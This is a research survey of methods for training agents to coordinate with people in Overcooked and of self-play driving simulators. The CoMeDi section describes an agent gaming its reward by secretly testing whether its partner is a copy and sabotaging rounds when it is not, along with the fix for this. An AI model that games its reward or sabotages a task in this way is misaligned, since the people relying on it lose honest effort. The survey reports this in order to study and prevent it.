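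Differences in skill therefore helped more than differences in convention. One likely reason is that unskilled partners leave objects in odd places and stand in the way, so the agent encounters situations that two skilled cooks never create. Gessler and colleagues' experiment with varied starting states is consistent with this explanation.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds each with changing partners. After every two rounds, the players said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a population-play agent or a human-aware agent trained with a clone (p < .001 for each). Players also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all three, though the preference over the human-aware agent was only narrowly significant (p = .047).

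The fictitious co-play agent's habits were closer to people's than the other agents' were. In kitchens with two pots, the researchers scored how evenly each player used them, from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot). People averaged 0.14 and the fictitious co-play agent 0.11, so it used one pot about 55.5% of the time. All the other agents used one pot much more than the other. The fictitious co-play agent also spent more time moving than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck less often. One player wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

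Population play did better here than in the 2019 experiment. With 32 agents instead of three, it clearly beat self-play, and its teams with people delivered about as many soups as the human-aware agent's teams. Its poor results in 2019 may therefore have come partly from the small population.

The comparison with the human-aware agent is less decisive than it looks. The DeepMind team had only five recorded games per kitchen, and used half for the training clone and half for the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17. The team reports that its clones performed much like the originals, but its human-aware agent stuck to one pot, whereas the 2019 agent used whichever pot suited the situation. The study shows that a varied pool of programs can beat one crude clone, but not whether the pool would beat a better human model or several clones of different skill.

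Dizdarević and colleagues found the opposite in two-player Hanabi, where a best response to a clone beat partner-pool training. Hanabi depends much more on agreed signals than Overcooked does, and a pool of programs is unlikely to find the signals that a human community has written down.

### What counts as a different partner

Training many agents and hoping that they differ is wasteful, so later methods reward the difference directly. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, give each agent in the pool a bonus for doing what the pool as a whole seldom does. If the pool has n agents, its average policy is

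π̄(a) = (1/n)·Σ πᵢ(a),

and an agent that takes action a earns the reward of the game plus −α·log π̄(a), where α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that at a fork in the kitchen, four of five agents always go left and one always goes right. Going left then earns a bonus of 0.22α and going right 1.61α, so agents will spread out over both routes unless one is much worse. On average, the bonus equals the entropy of π̄, a measure of how evenly the pool's actions are spread.

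However, high entropy in the average policy does not guarantee a range of conventions. The average is half left and half right if half the agents always go left and the other half always go right, but also if every agent tosses a coin to pick a side. Zhao and colleagues saw both more variety and more random-looking play in their pool.

They also made the new agent practice more often with the partners it did badly with, because an agent that maximizes its average score can neglect them. When paired with the human proxy, the resulting agent beat fictitious co-play in all five kitchens, though its pool of partners was half the size. When paired with people from Mechanical Turk, it had the highest average score of five methods, about the same as two people playing together.

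The same paper gives a precise argument for variety. If at least one partner in the pool behaves almost exactly like a given person, then the agent's score with that partner sets a lower limit on its score with the person. The agent raises this limit by practicing with the partners it scores worst with. But the argument needs a very close match, because small differences between the person and the nearest partner add up over a long round, as a clone's errors do, and the worst-case guarantee soon becomes very weak. Checking whether the pool contains such a close match also requires observing people.

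*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* argues against measuring variety by actions at all. Two cooks can walk different routes and still work together perfectly, so an agent gains little from training with both. The paper's method, CoMeDi, treats two conventions as different only if a player following one does badly with a player following the other. It finds conventions one at a time, rewarding each new agent for scoring high with a copy of itself and low with the most compatible of the earlier agents.

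An agent can cheat to earn this reward. It can learn to put a plate somewhere odd at the start and watch whether its partner picks it up. If the partner does, the agent takes it to be a copy and cooks as usual. If not, the agent sabotages the round, which makes two nearly identical conventions look incompatible. CoMeDi counters this by starting some rounds with a random mixture of moves from copies and from earlier agents, then rewarding the agent for doing well from there. Because a partner that failed the test may still turn out to be a copy, the agent no longer benefits from sabotage.

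The researchers checked this in a small game. Two players on a line of five spaces score by landing on the same space, and stepping off the end brings a large penalty. Without the mixed rounds, players stepped off in 16% of games between the new agent and an earlier one, compared with 0% when the mixed rounds were included.

In a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the agent trained with CoMeDi's pool averaged 3.68, against 2.24 for one whose pool varied only in its actions and 2.08 for self-play. An expert human partner averaged 3.25 (p = .045 for the difference from CoMeDi). The researchers also compared 5,000 observed situations from play with people against the pool's eight conventions. Fewer than half clearly matched any one convention, and many of the rest fell between conventions or outside them. Half of the clear matches were to the convention that ordinary self-play had found,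 and three of the eight conventions matched almost nothing, so much of the pool's variety was of no use with these people. No player stuck to a single convention throughout.

### Partners that take detours

A half-trained agent makes mistakes because it has not yet learned the task, but a person may know the task well and still do it in a roundabout way. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to produce partners that behave like that person. They penalize a partner for coming near a randomly chosen state of the game, such as standing at a certain spot in a corridor. The partner still has to make soup, so it learns a sensible detour, which varies with the penalized state. Penalizing an essential step, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, so the program gradually learns to choose such states less often. The main agent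 spends half its rounds with a copy of itself and half with one of these partners, without knowing which state the partner is avoiding.

State blocking did best in a game where four agents start at the center of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. With unfamiliar agents, fictitious co-play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957.

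Forty people played one-minute rounds of Overcooked with this agent and several others. It had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery, and the players rated it the smoothest to work with. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each environment, which may explain some of its lead.

Sheng and Paleja doubt that variety will ever be enough, because people can behave in too many ways to list, especially in larger teams. An agent trained to get by with everyone may also settle for a safe routine and fail to develop the teamwork that a good partner makes possible. They also reward agents for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something useful next. A separate network learns to recognize which team in the pool the current play most resembles. During training, the final agent earns a bonus for moving the play toward the style of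 higher-scoring teams.

They tested this with 30 people. Ten played alone with the machine, and 20 played in pairs with it as the third cook. The agent scored significantly higher than both a maximum-entropy agent and another rival in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In one of these, a single person and the machine had to pass ingredients along a chain in a long kitchen, and the agent averaged 251, compared with 217 for the maximum-entropy agent. With only ten teams in each condition, the study could easily have missed smaller gains in the other four combinations.

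### One partner, many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested Carroll and colleagues' 2019 conjecture that training on many kitchens might fix self-play. Their agents train only with copies of themselves, but the environment changes from round to round.

They began with a toy game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares, each equally far from both players. Every step costs 1 point, and both players earn 3 points whenever they occupy different green squares. Either player can take either square, so there are two equally good solutions. In a fixed grid, a self-play agent can learn to always go up, regardless of what its partner does. This works until the agent is paired with another that has also learned to go up, because both then head for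 the same square.

Fictitious co-play did better because its pool contained partners of both kinds, so the agent could learn to take whichever square the partner left. But it had learned this on one grid and failed when the researchers moved the squares. For the cross-environment agents, the squares and starting positions changed every round, so no fixed sequence of moves could have worked. They had to attend to where the squares were and, it seems, to where the partner was heading.

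In a 100-step round, a perfect player loses 1 point in each of the first three steps and gains 2 in each of the other 97. The total is 191 points, or 95.5% of the 200 that a player who started on the square would earn. The cross-environment agents reached 93.1% with unfamiliar partners on the one grid the researchers had kept out of their training.

Moving the squares does not rule out every private convention. Two copies could still learn that the red player always takes the upper square, wherever the squares are. Jha and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they added a second pair of squares, in pink, so that players could score on either color. The score with unfamiliar partners fell to 40%, still better than fictitious co-play (25%) and self-play (8%), which had both trained on the test grid. With more solutions available, varied environments alone no longer produced good coordination.

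For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that generates kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and puts onions, plates, pots and serving counters in random places, making sure that the players can still make soup. It can produce about 10^17 kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard ones from training, so the agents had to deal with new kitchens as well as new partners.

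In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained on a single kitchen by fictitious co-play delivered nothing, while the cross-environment agents still scored. But the new kitchens had the same walls as the old ones, so this is only weak evidence of how the agents would do in rooms of an unfamiliar shape.

Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent scored higher than fictitious co-play (p < .001), even though only fictitious co-play had trained in those kitchens. It also bumped into people less than any other agent, and people rated it highly for adapting to them and for not being frustrating. This largely supports the 2019 conjecture. Self-play can produce a decent partner for people in these kitchens if the training kitchens vary enough.

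A method called E3T produced the highest score. In E3T, an agent trains with a partly random copy of itself while an extra network learns to predict the partner's actions. But people preferred the cross-environment agents, and rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly above E3T. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents score lower because they give way to people, which means they also follow a person's poor plans.

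Whether varied kitchens or varied partners work better is also unsettled. When Kang and colleagues paired separately trained agents from each method, fictitious co-play did better than cross-environment training in three of the four kitchens they report in detail. In Counter Circuit, the scores were 107 and 52. Unlike in the study by Jha and colleagues, the cross-environment agents trained for 100 times as many steps as the fictitious co-play agents, so a lack of training does not explain the result.

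### Joining the two kinds of variety

Jha and colleagues combined varied partners with varied kitchens by adding E3T's noisy partners to their generated kitchens. The combined agent did poorly, averaging 28 with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, where the original averaged 131. The researchers suspect that so much variation at once requires larger networks and longer training.

More recently, Zhang and colleagues found a combination that works, which they call cross-environment co-play (CECP). They first train six agents by self-play, each on a long series of generated kitchens, and save an early, middle and late copy of each agent, as in fictitious co-play. The final agent then trains with these 18 frozen copies, so it meets different partners in different kitchens.

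They also give the agent an extra task. Its network compresses what it has seen so far in the round into a list of numbers, z. From z and its own next action, it has to predict the next state of the game. The training objective is

J − λ·L,

where J is the expected return, L measures how badly the agent predicts the next state, and λ sets how much the predictions count. The rules of Overcooked are fixed and both players can see the whole kitchen. Once the agent knows its own action, the only thing left to predict is what its partner will do. To predict the state well, it therefore has to learn to anticipate the partner.

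Without this task, the agent did clearly worse with partners from other training runs. The researchers did not test this version with human partners, so they have not shown that prediction is why the full agent works better with people.

They tested the full version with people, against five other methods including fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy pools, CoMeDi and cross-environment training. Each of the 73 participants played in one kitchen, either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, for one round of 200 timesteps with each of the six agents. The new agent had the highest average score in both kitchens, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. By a measure based on the partners' actions, its pool of partners was slightly less varied than the one for fictitious co-play and much less varied than CoMeDi's, so a more varied pool doesn't by itself explain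 the difference.

The six agents did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in the study by Jha and colleagues, or any agent trained on human recordings. The tests with people by Zhao, Kang, Jha, and Sheng and Paleja, and the CoMeDi study, also had no agent trained on human recordings. The claim that varied programs make better training partners than human models still rests on the 2021 comparison with a human model cloned from a few games per kitchen.

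### A model of the partner after all

CECP agents contain a human model, if that means any program that predicts what a person will do. Zhang and colleagues inferred the partner's next move from the agent's predicted state, and these inferences predicted people's movements well above chance. They were more accurate for people who played well.

The network also represented its partner's skill. A simple classifier could predict from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, and it became more accurate as the round went on. The same approach failed for an agent trained on varied kitchens alone. When the researchers applied the classifier to rounds with people, the people it labeled as late copies had the most experience with the game on average, though the labels matched experience only loosely.

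The agent acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it is carrying an onion, the upper pot holds two and the right-hand pot holds one. With a skilled partner, it usually drops the onion in the right-hand pot, which is nearer, apparently because the partner is likely to bring another. With an unskilled partner, it more often walks to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. A human model is meant to provide this kind of allowance for a partner's weakness. But the researchers acknowledge that z captures a partner's general skill better than it captures the partner's next action.

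Other methods in this family also depend on some knowledge of the partner, because an agent that must do well with many kinds of partner needs some way to tell them apart. E3T and state blocking both predict the partner's actions. In Counter Circuit, removing the predictions lowered the score of Kang and colleagues' agent with unfamiliar agents from 168 to 142, while removing the blocked partners lowered it to 38, so varied partners helped much more than prediction there. Even Jha and colleagues, who set out to avoid modeling partners, found that their agents could not learn Dual Destination without a memory of the round.

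Good results without human data suggest that, in this game, an agent can learn a serviceable model of people entirely from partners that are programs. They are not evidence that a human model is useless. Researchers who avoid human data can accept this, because a model learned from programs supports their claim that an agent can do without recordings of people.

### Can programs stand in for human bias?

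How far this approach extends beyond Overcooked depends on whether the pool of programs includes the ways people behave. The programs' mistakes can have different causes from people's. A half-trained agent is slow because it has not learned the recipe, and a person is slow because the game is fast, but an agent working with either one faces much the same problem. Unskilled programs are therefore a reasonable substitute for human partners in Overcooked.

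Varied partners are a worse substitute for human data when people's errors are consistent. In the tower task by Kwon and colleagues, people who built with the robot chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, although the unstable one was worth slightly more on average. Suppose a designer trains a robot for this task with equal numbers of fully trained, half-trained and untrained partners. The fully trained partners learn to build the unstable tower, and the others choose at random, so the pool builds the unstable tower two-thirds of the time. The robot's best response to this pool is to reach first for the cup that the unstable tower needs, which would be the wrong cup in three out of four trials with people.

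The pool contains partners who build the stable tower, so the agent will have learned how to help once it sees what the person is doing. This variety prepares an agent to recover from a wrong guess, but the guess itself reflects how common each behavior is in the pool, and only data about people can correct that. A cook with 400 timesteps has plenty of time to recover, but a car turning left across traffic may not.

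Fictitious co-play also assumes that people want what the game rewards, since every partner in the pool, including those still early in training, learns from that reward. Strouse and colleagues concede that if the reward is a poor match for how people approach the task, their method may well produce poor partners. Someone might like to keep the counters clear or insist on carrying every soup to the window. These preferences are different from a lack of skill, so adding more partners trained only to score points will not reproduce them. Simulating such people requires partners with their own rewards, which hidden-utility self-play provides.

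## Treating bias as a hidden preference

In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, and either soup earns 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better choice. A soup with both ingredients earns nothing. If someone who dislikes onions starts filling a pot with tomatoes, an agent trained by fictitious co-play keeps adding onions and ruins the soup. Its training partners had all learned to maximize the score, so they cooked only onion soup, and the agent never had a reason to use tomatoes.

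Yu, Gao and colleagues use this example in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* to introduce hidden-utility self-play. Like fictitious co-play, it needs no recordings of people, but half of the agent's training partners have their own rewards, which may favor tomatoes over points. The designer has to think about what people might want, as with built-in biases, but doesn't need to know how common or how strong each preference is.

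### Partners with their own rewards

During training, the agent receives the game's points, while its partner receives a hidden reward that only the partner can see:

R = w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + …

Each φ records whether a certain event has just happened, and its weight w is what the partner gains or loses from that event. For the kitchens with only onions, Yu and colleagues chose these events and weights:

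| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the supply | −10, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the supply | 0, 10 |
| Taking a finished soup from the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| Earning the game's points | 0, 1 |

This allows 216 combinations. For example, a partner might receive the game's points but lose 10 whenever it delivers a soup itself. It would then gain 20 points when the agent delivers a soup but only 10 when it delivers one itself, so it will tend to leave deliveries to the agent.

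The researchers drew 36 sets of weights at random for each kitchen. For each set, they trained a partner and an agent together, each pursuing its own reward, and kept the partner. Different weights often lead to the same behavior, so the researchers counted how often each event occurred in each partner's games. They then picked 18 partners for half of the training pool, one at a time, always adding the one whose counts differed most from those of the partners already picked. The other half were early, middle and late copies of six agents that Yu and colleagues had trained to maximize the score, with the maximum-entropy bonus for variety. The final agent, which has a memory of the round, trained with random partners from this pool to earn as many game points as possible.

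Both design choices improved the agent's score in Counter Circuit, where it averaged 107 points with the human proxy. Keeping all 36 hidden-reward partners made the pool larger but lowered the average to 84, and leaving out the score-maximizing partners lowered it to 97. Partners with more distinct behavior do not always help, however. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built an unusually varied pool for Overcooked and found that it led to worse coordination with new partners.

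### Tests with scripted partners

Yu and colleagues wrote simple programs with strong preferences and checked that none matched a partner in the pool. One program only put tomatoes in pots. With this partner in Distant Tomato, the hidden-utility agent scored 277.9, or about 14 soups, while three agents trained only with score-maximizing partners scored between 15.6 and 23.3, or about one soup. In Counter Circuit, with a program that kept leaving onions on the middle counter, the hidden-utility agent scored about 148 and the others at most 112. With several other programs, the hidden-utility agent had little or no advantage.

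The tomato result is impressive, but the designers had prepared for it. In the kitchens with tomatoes, the possible weights for picking up a tomato were 0, 10 and 20, while those for picking up an onion were −5, 0 and 5, so the pool leaned toward tomatoes from the start. In Distant Tomato, all agents also earned bonuses in their final training for helpful moves, such as fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes. Agents whose partners never started a tomato soup presumably had few chances to earn these bonuses. The test shows that the method works when the designer has anticipated the right preference, but it is weaker evidence that random weights will produce a preference nobody thought of.

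### The study with 60 people

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. In the first stage, participants played with four agents for as long as they liked and ranked the agents by helpfulness. Carroll and colleagues had discarded games in which players seemed to be testing the agent, but these researchers encouraged people to explore. In the second stage, each person played 24 games and tried to score as many points as possible. The agents waited seven timesteps before every move because people in earlier trials had disliked working with a much faster partner.

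In free play, people preferred the hidden-utility agent in four of the five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, they ranked the maximum-entropy agent higher, even though Yu and colleagues report that only the hidden-utility agent made way for people it was blocking.

The table gives the average scores from the second stage. Trajectory diversity, another partner-pool method, rewards partners for playing out their rounds differently.

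| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

The four agents scored nearly the same in the two simplest kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-utility agent led by about one soup a game and passed onions across the counter more often than the others did. Its largest lead was in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and three recipes. There it took 5.6 soups a game from the middle pot, while the other agents took between 1.3 and 2.0 and mostly kept to the pot in front of them. The 2019 self-play agents similarly used only one of two pots. The gain in Many Orders may therefore have come from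 more varied practice rather than from handling a partner's preferences.

In Distant Tomato, the kitchen the researchers designed to test preferences, the hidden-utility agent brought no gain in points. Onion soup is the better choice there, so people trying to score had good reason to cook it. An agent that keeps using onions may even have helped by steering them toward it, though the differences in score are small compared with the variation between games. The hidden-utility agent was the only one that ever correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot of tomatoes, about 1.4 times a game, and it spoiled fewer soups. People commonly called it the best partner in that kitchen, and Yu and colleagues had expected the benefit of following people's preferences to appear in these rankings. They treat people's feedback as the main measure because someone with a strong preference may score poorly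 with any partner.

### When training details outweigh the method

To compare the methods fairly, Yu and colleagues retrained the rival agents with the same pool size and amount of training as their own agents. They used the human proxies that Carroll and colleagues had released and the same version of the game. The table gives scores with those proxies from one of the two starting positions.

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
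|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | 141.1 | 92.7 | 54.5 |
| Fictitious co-play, retrained | 282.8 | 161.3 | 95.9 |
| Trajectory diversity, retrained | 289.3 | 150.8 | 60.1 |
| Maximum entropy, retrained | 291.7 | 161.8 | 108.8 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 300.3 | 160.0 | 107.4 |

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, retrained fictitious co-play scored twice as much as the best agent in the earlier literature, a gain of about 142 points. Hidden-utility self-play scored less than 18 points higher than the retrained agent. In the other two kitchens, hidden-utility self-play did no better than a well-trained maximum-entropy agent.

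The researchers had changed several things at once. Their final agents trained for 100 million timesteps, while Zhao and colleagues list 11 million per agent for the original maximum-entropy method. The pool held 36 partners instead of 15, the final agent had a memory, and each update drew on games with many partners instead of one. Running 50 or 100 games in parallel instead of 300 made the hidden-utility agent's training unstable, and in three of the five kitchens it broke down. More training exposes an agent to more situations, so the large gains fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that many failures in Overcooked come from situations the agent has never seen.

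Even the value of a single component can depend on these settings. Zhao and colleagues found that their agent needed extra practice with its most difficult partners. When Yu and colleagues added such practice to their version, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 109 to 94.

This is a problem for the whole field. One group may report a higher score than another because it trained for longer, so a difference of 10 or 20 points between papers is almost meaningless. Retraining every method under the same settings is much better but not a complete solution, because the people who choose the settings usually have their own method in the comparison.

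### What the proxies leave out

Yu and colleagues also checked how well the proxies represent people. For each game, they calculated the share of onions one player put in the pots and the share of soups that player delivered. A cook who only fills pots and never serves would be at one extreme. Recorded games between people covered a wide range of combinations, while games played by the proxies covered only a narrow part of that range. An agent can therefore do well with a proxy without having to adapt to someone who divides the work in an unusual way. Agents trained with a clone of human play also have an advantage when tested with proxies, so *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested them only with real people.

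A human proxy can be misleading. In the later *ZSC-Eval* study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) retrained agents with several methods and had 145 people play with them in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, teams of people and hidden-utility agents scored highest, followed by fictitious co-play and maximum entropy. With the human proxy, the order of these three was reversed. In Coordination Ring, the hidden-utility agent came third with people, behind the other two. The study supports the earlier finding that the hidden-utility method helps in the more complex kitchen, but it is not a fully independent check because Wang and colleagues built their software on Yu and colleagues' code.

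Wang and colleagues propose a different set of artificial test partners, which they also train with weighted events. In their Overcooked tests, hidden-utility self-play ranked first 48% of the time, more than any other method, but it had an advantage because it trains with similar partners. Such partners have since become common in tests, for instance in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026). It is unknown how the method compares with the newest ones when real people play. Zhang and colleagues, for example, left it out of their study with people.

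### Every fixed habit fits some reward

Yu and colleagues support their method with a lemma. For any fixed policy a person might follow, there is a hidden reward that makes it part of an equilibrium, in which neither the person nor the agent can gain by changing policy alone. The proof uses the noisily rational formula in reverse. If a person chooses action a with probability P(a) and action b with probability P(b), the formula fits when

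R(a) − R(b) = (1/θ)·ln(P(a)/P(b)).

In Kwon and colleagues' preliminary studies, 84% of people chose the stable tower, more than the noisily rational model can predict from the points alone. But with θ = 1, a hidden reward that is ln(0.84/0.16) ≈ 1.66 higher for the stable tower than for the unstable one predicts exactly 84%. In a longer task, the calculation must also account for what each action leads to later. The proof doesn't fix the reward for the most likely action in each situation, so infinitely many hidden rewards fit the same person's choices.

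Because of the lemma, a designer doesn't have to decide whether someone avoids a risk because of loss aversion, distorted probabilities or plain dislike. Some hidden reward will reproduce the behavior in each case. Yu and colleagues also prove that there is a mixture of hidden rewards for which the best agent would do almost as well with real people as any agent could. But the proof does not identify that mixture, and finding it would require data on how people play, which the method is meant to do without.

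The lemma also assumes that people don't adapt. A fixed policy depends only on the current state of the game, so it cannot describe someone who gives up on tomatoes after watching the agent fetch onions for a minute. The hidden-reward partners have no memory either, so they can step around an agent in their way but cannot learn its habits. Training with them doesn't teach an agent that its behavior could change a person's plan.

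The lemma allows any reward, but in practice the program tries only weighted sums of events that a designer has listed, which limits the method further. For example, the list for the onion kitchens contains nothing about counters, so it can't describe a cook who likes to keep them clear. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing events takes knowledge of the task. This is easy in a kitchen with a handful of objects, but a designer could hardly list everything that might matter to someone in a real home.

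A language model might do some of this work. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash describe different kinds of partner, such as a cook who specializes in bringing onions to the pot, and write a program for each. For comparison, they trained other partners with rewards that a language model had written for the same descriptions. A model judging the recorded games found the intended behavior in 66% of the programs' games and 43% of the reward-trained partners' games. A reward specifies a habit only indirectly, because a partner may earn it in some other way. Agents trained with the programs also scored higher with unfamiliar partners in all four games, but those partners were scripted, not human.

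### When a mistake looks like a wish

The lemma fits a reward to any fixed policy, including one based on a mistake. Suppose two cooks fill every pot with tomatoes. One likes tomato soup. The other wants points and wrongly believes that tomato soup earns more. They act identically, so the same hidden reward describes both.

Treating bias as a hidden preference is harmless as long as the agent only has to coordinate with the person. If a pot already holds two tomatoes and the cook is going to continue in the same way, the agent should add a third, whatever the reason for the first two. To choose that action, it only needs to predict what the cook will do.

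The reason for a cook's choice matters once the agent can give advice. Suppose, for illustration, that a pair can deliver 16 onion soups or 10 tomato soups in a round. An assistant that treats the hidden reward as what the cook wants will help both cooks make tomato soup. The first cook is happy, but the second ends up with 200 points instead of 320, a loss that one sentence about the scoring would have prevented. An assistant that only maximizes points will correct the second cook, but it will also keep urging the first to make onion soup, which that person doesn't want.

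This choice doesn't arise for hidden-utility self-play in Overcooked, where the agent can't speak. The final agent tries to score points in the game and treats its partner's habits as fixed. It helps the tomato lover because a finished tomato soup earns more than a spoiled one, not because the person likes tomatoes. The agent has no reason to respect a preference that doesn't affect the score.

An assistant that gives advice needs to represent a person's goals and biases separately. The assistant in De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* does this while advising a person who makes the final decisions and cannot fully specify the goal. It models the person's biases because a biased person may reject good advice, and an assistant that ignored this could conclude that the advice did not suit the person's goal. Since an assistant cannot distinguish goals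 from biases by actions alone, its designer has to make some assumptions about how people err.

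## Whether large-scale self-play makes human models unnecessary: the case of driving

Driving is a harder test of whether agents need human models than Overcooked is, because a wrong guess about another person can cause a crash. Researchers have also run self-play for driving at very large scale, so if enough training can replace knowledge of people, it should do so here.

### Sharing the road with strangers

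Players in Overcooked share a goal, but drivers have their own destinations. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes driving as a mixed-motive game, in which people pursue separate goals but need shared norms to reach them safely.

Suppose two cars arrive at a gap wide enough for one. If one waits, it loses two seconds and the other loses none. If both wait, each loses four seconds, and if both go, they crash. Each driver would rather go first, but both are better off when only one waits. These outcomes don't determine which driver should wait, so drivers settle it by convention, such as giving priority to the car on the main road. Merging and passing depend on similar conventions, and drivers rely on strangers to know them.

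Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a self-play agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. A designer therefore has to supply people's conventions through the reward, the map or recordings of human driving.

### Gigaflow

The best evidence for self-play comes from Gigaflow, a driving simulator from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train one network over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers without any human driving data. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

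Up to 150 road users shared each map, and the same network controlled them all. To make them drive differently, the researchers gave each one a random vehicle size and random reward weights. The penalty for a collision, for example, was

α + 0.1·v,

where v is the speed in meters per second and α is a number between 0 and 3, drawn at the start of each trip. Other weights set the penalties for running red lights, braking hard and straying from the lane. Some drivers became cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. The network knew the weights of the driver it was controlling but not those of the drivers around it.

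These hidden weights work like the partners' rewards in hidden-utility self-play. A driver who stops at a yellow light more readily than the fines justify, like those in Kwon and colleagues' survey, could appear in this traffic as a driver with a high penalty for running red lights. But the researchers drew most of the weights evenly from a range, so cautious drivers may not have been as common in training as on real roads.

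The simulator also included very simple, hand-written models of human error. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The researchers left these drivers' experience out of the training data, so the network learned to cope with these errors without learning to make them.

In the best-known result, the trained agent drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For reference, the researchers note that Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the agent was driving among 50 copies of itself, all set to be cautious. The researchers had also removed the random disturbances they used in training and made every driver perceive vehicles as slightly larger than they were. This self-play result therefore doesn't measure how the agent would do among unfamiliar drivers.

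The same network also beat the best earlier systems on three public benchmarks, with scores of 94.7 against 88.3 on CARLA, 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax. The last two start from recorded traffic, and the paper describes the agent as driving "amidst human drivers". Once a test begins, however, a formula called the intelligent driver model takes over the other vehicles. It sets each vehicle's acceleration to

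a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the preferred speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap the vehicle tries to keep. On an empty road at half its preferred speed, a vehicle accelerates at 94% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks below s\*, the result is negative and the vehicle brakes. Nothing in the formula makes a driver hesitate, wave someone through or misjudge what another driver is about to do.

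### How human-like the driving was

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the driving "naturalistic" partly on the basis of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. In this test, a program receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight. The score measures how likely the real road users' speeds, distances and other behavior would be if the simulation were correct.

| What controls the road users | Realism score |
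|---|---|
| Recorded people | 0.722 |
| Best imitation model in the comparison | 0.659 |
| Gigaflow | 0.619 |
| Nothing (every road user stays still) | 0.501 |
| Random movement | 0.155 |

Gigaflow beat several models that had learned from human recordings, which is impressive for a system trained without any. But motionless traffic scored 0.501, and Gigaflow's score was only about halfway between that and the score for the human recordings. Gigaflow did best on avoiding collisions, where motionless cars did equally well. On speed it scored 0.26, compared with 0.56 for the recordings.

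The simulated pedestrians were also less realistic than the cars. *SHRED* (2026) notes that all of Gigaflow's road users, including pedestrians, moved by the same vehicle physics. For the realism test, the researchers replaced the pedestrians with ones that followed a simple rule, walking straight ahead and stopping when a collision was close.

### Which traffic rules emerged in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of their own city in Estonia, where they hope to deploy the result. They used random reward weights like Gigaflow's and no human driving data. They then placed the cars in constructed scenes and checked by hand whether they followed the traffic rules.

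| Scene | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| A turn that requires changing lanes first (128 scenes) | Turned from the correct lane in all but one, though for left turns they changed lanes only 1–3 seconds beforehand |
| A side road meeting a main road (63 scenes) | Never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| A pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk (64 scenes) | Stopped in 39% |
| A pedestrian already crossing (the same 64 scenes) | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15% |

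The side-road scenes are the clearest example of a convention that differs from people's. A line on the map marks where the car on the side road should give way, but hiding it changed the outcome in only one of the 63 scenes. Something else determined which car went first, and it worked because the same network was driving both. If one of these cars meets a human driver who has priority, and pulls out of a side road as though that driver will give way, neither will stop.

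The study is less informative about how the cars compare with human drivers, because Sisask and colleagues judged the cars against the rules and didn't test people in the same scenes. Human drivers don't always stop for a waiting pedestrian either, so the 39% could be worse than typical human driving or close to it.

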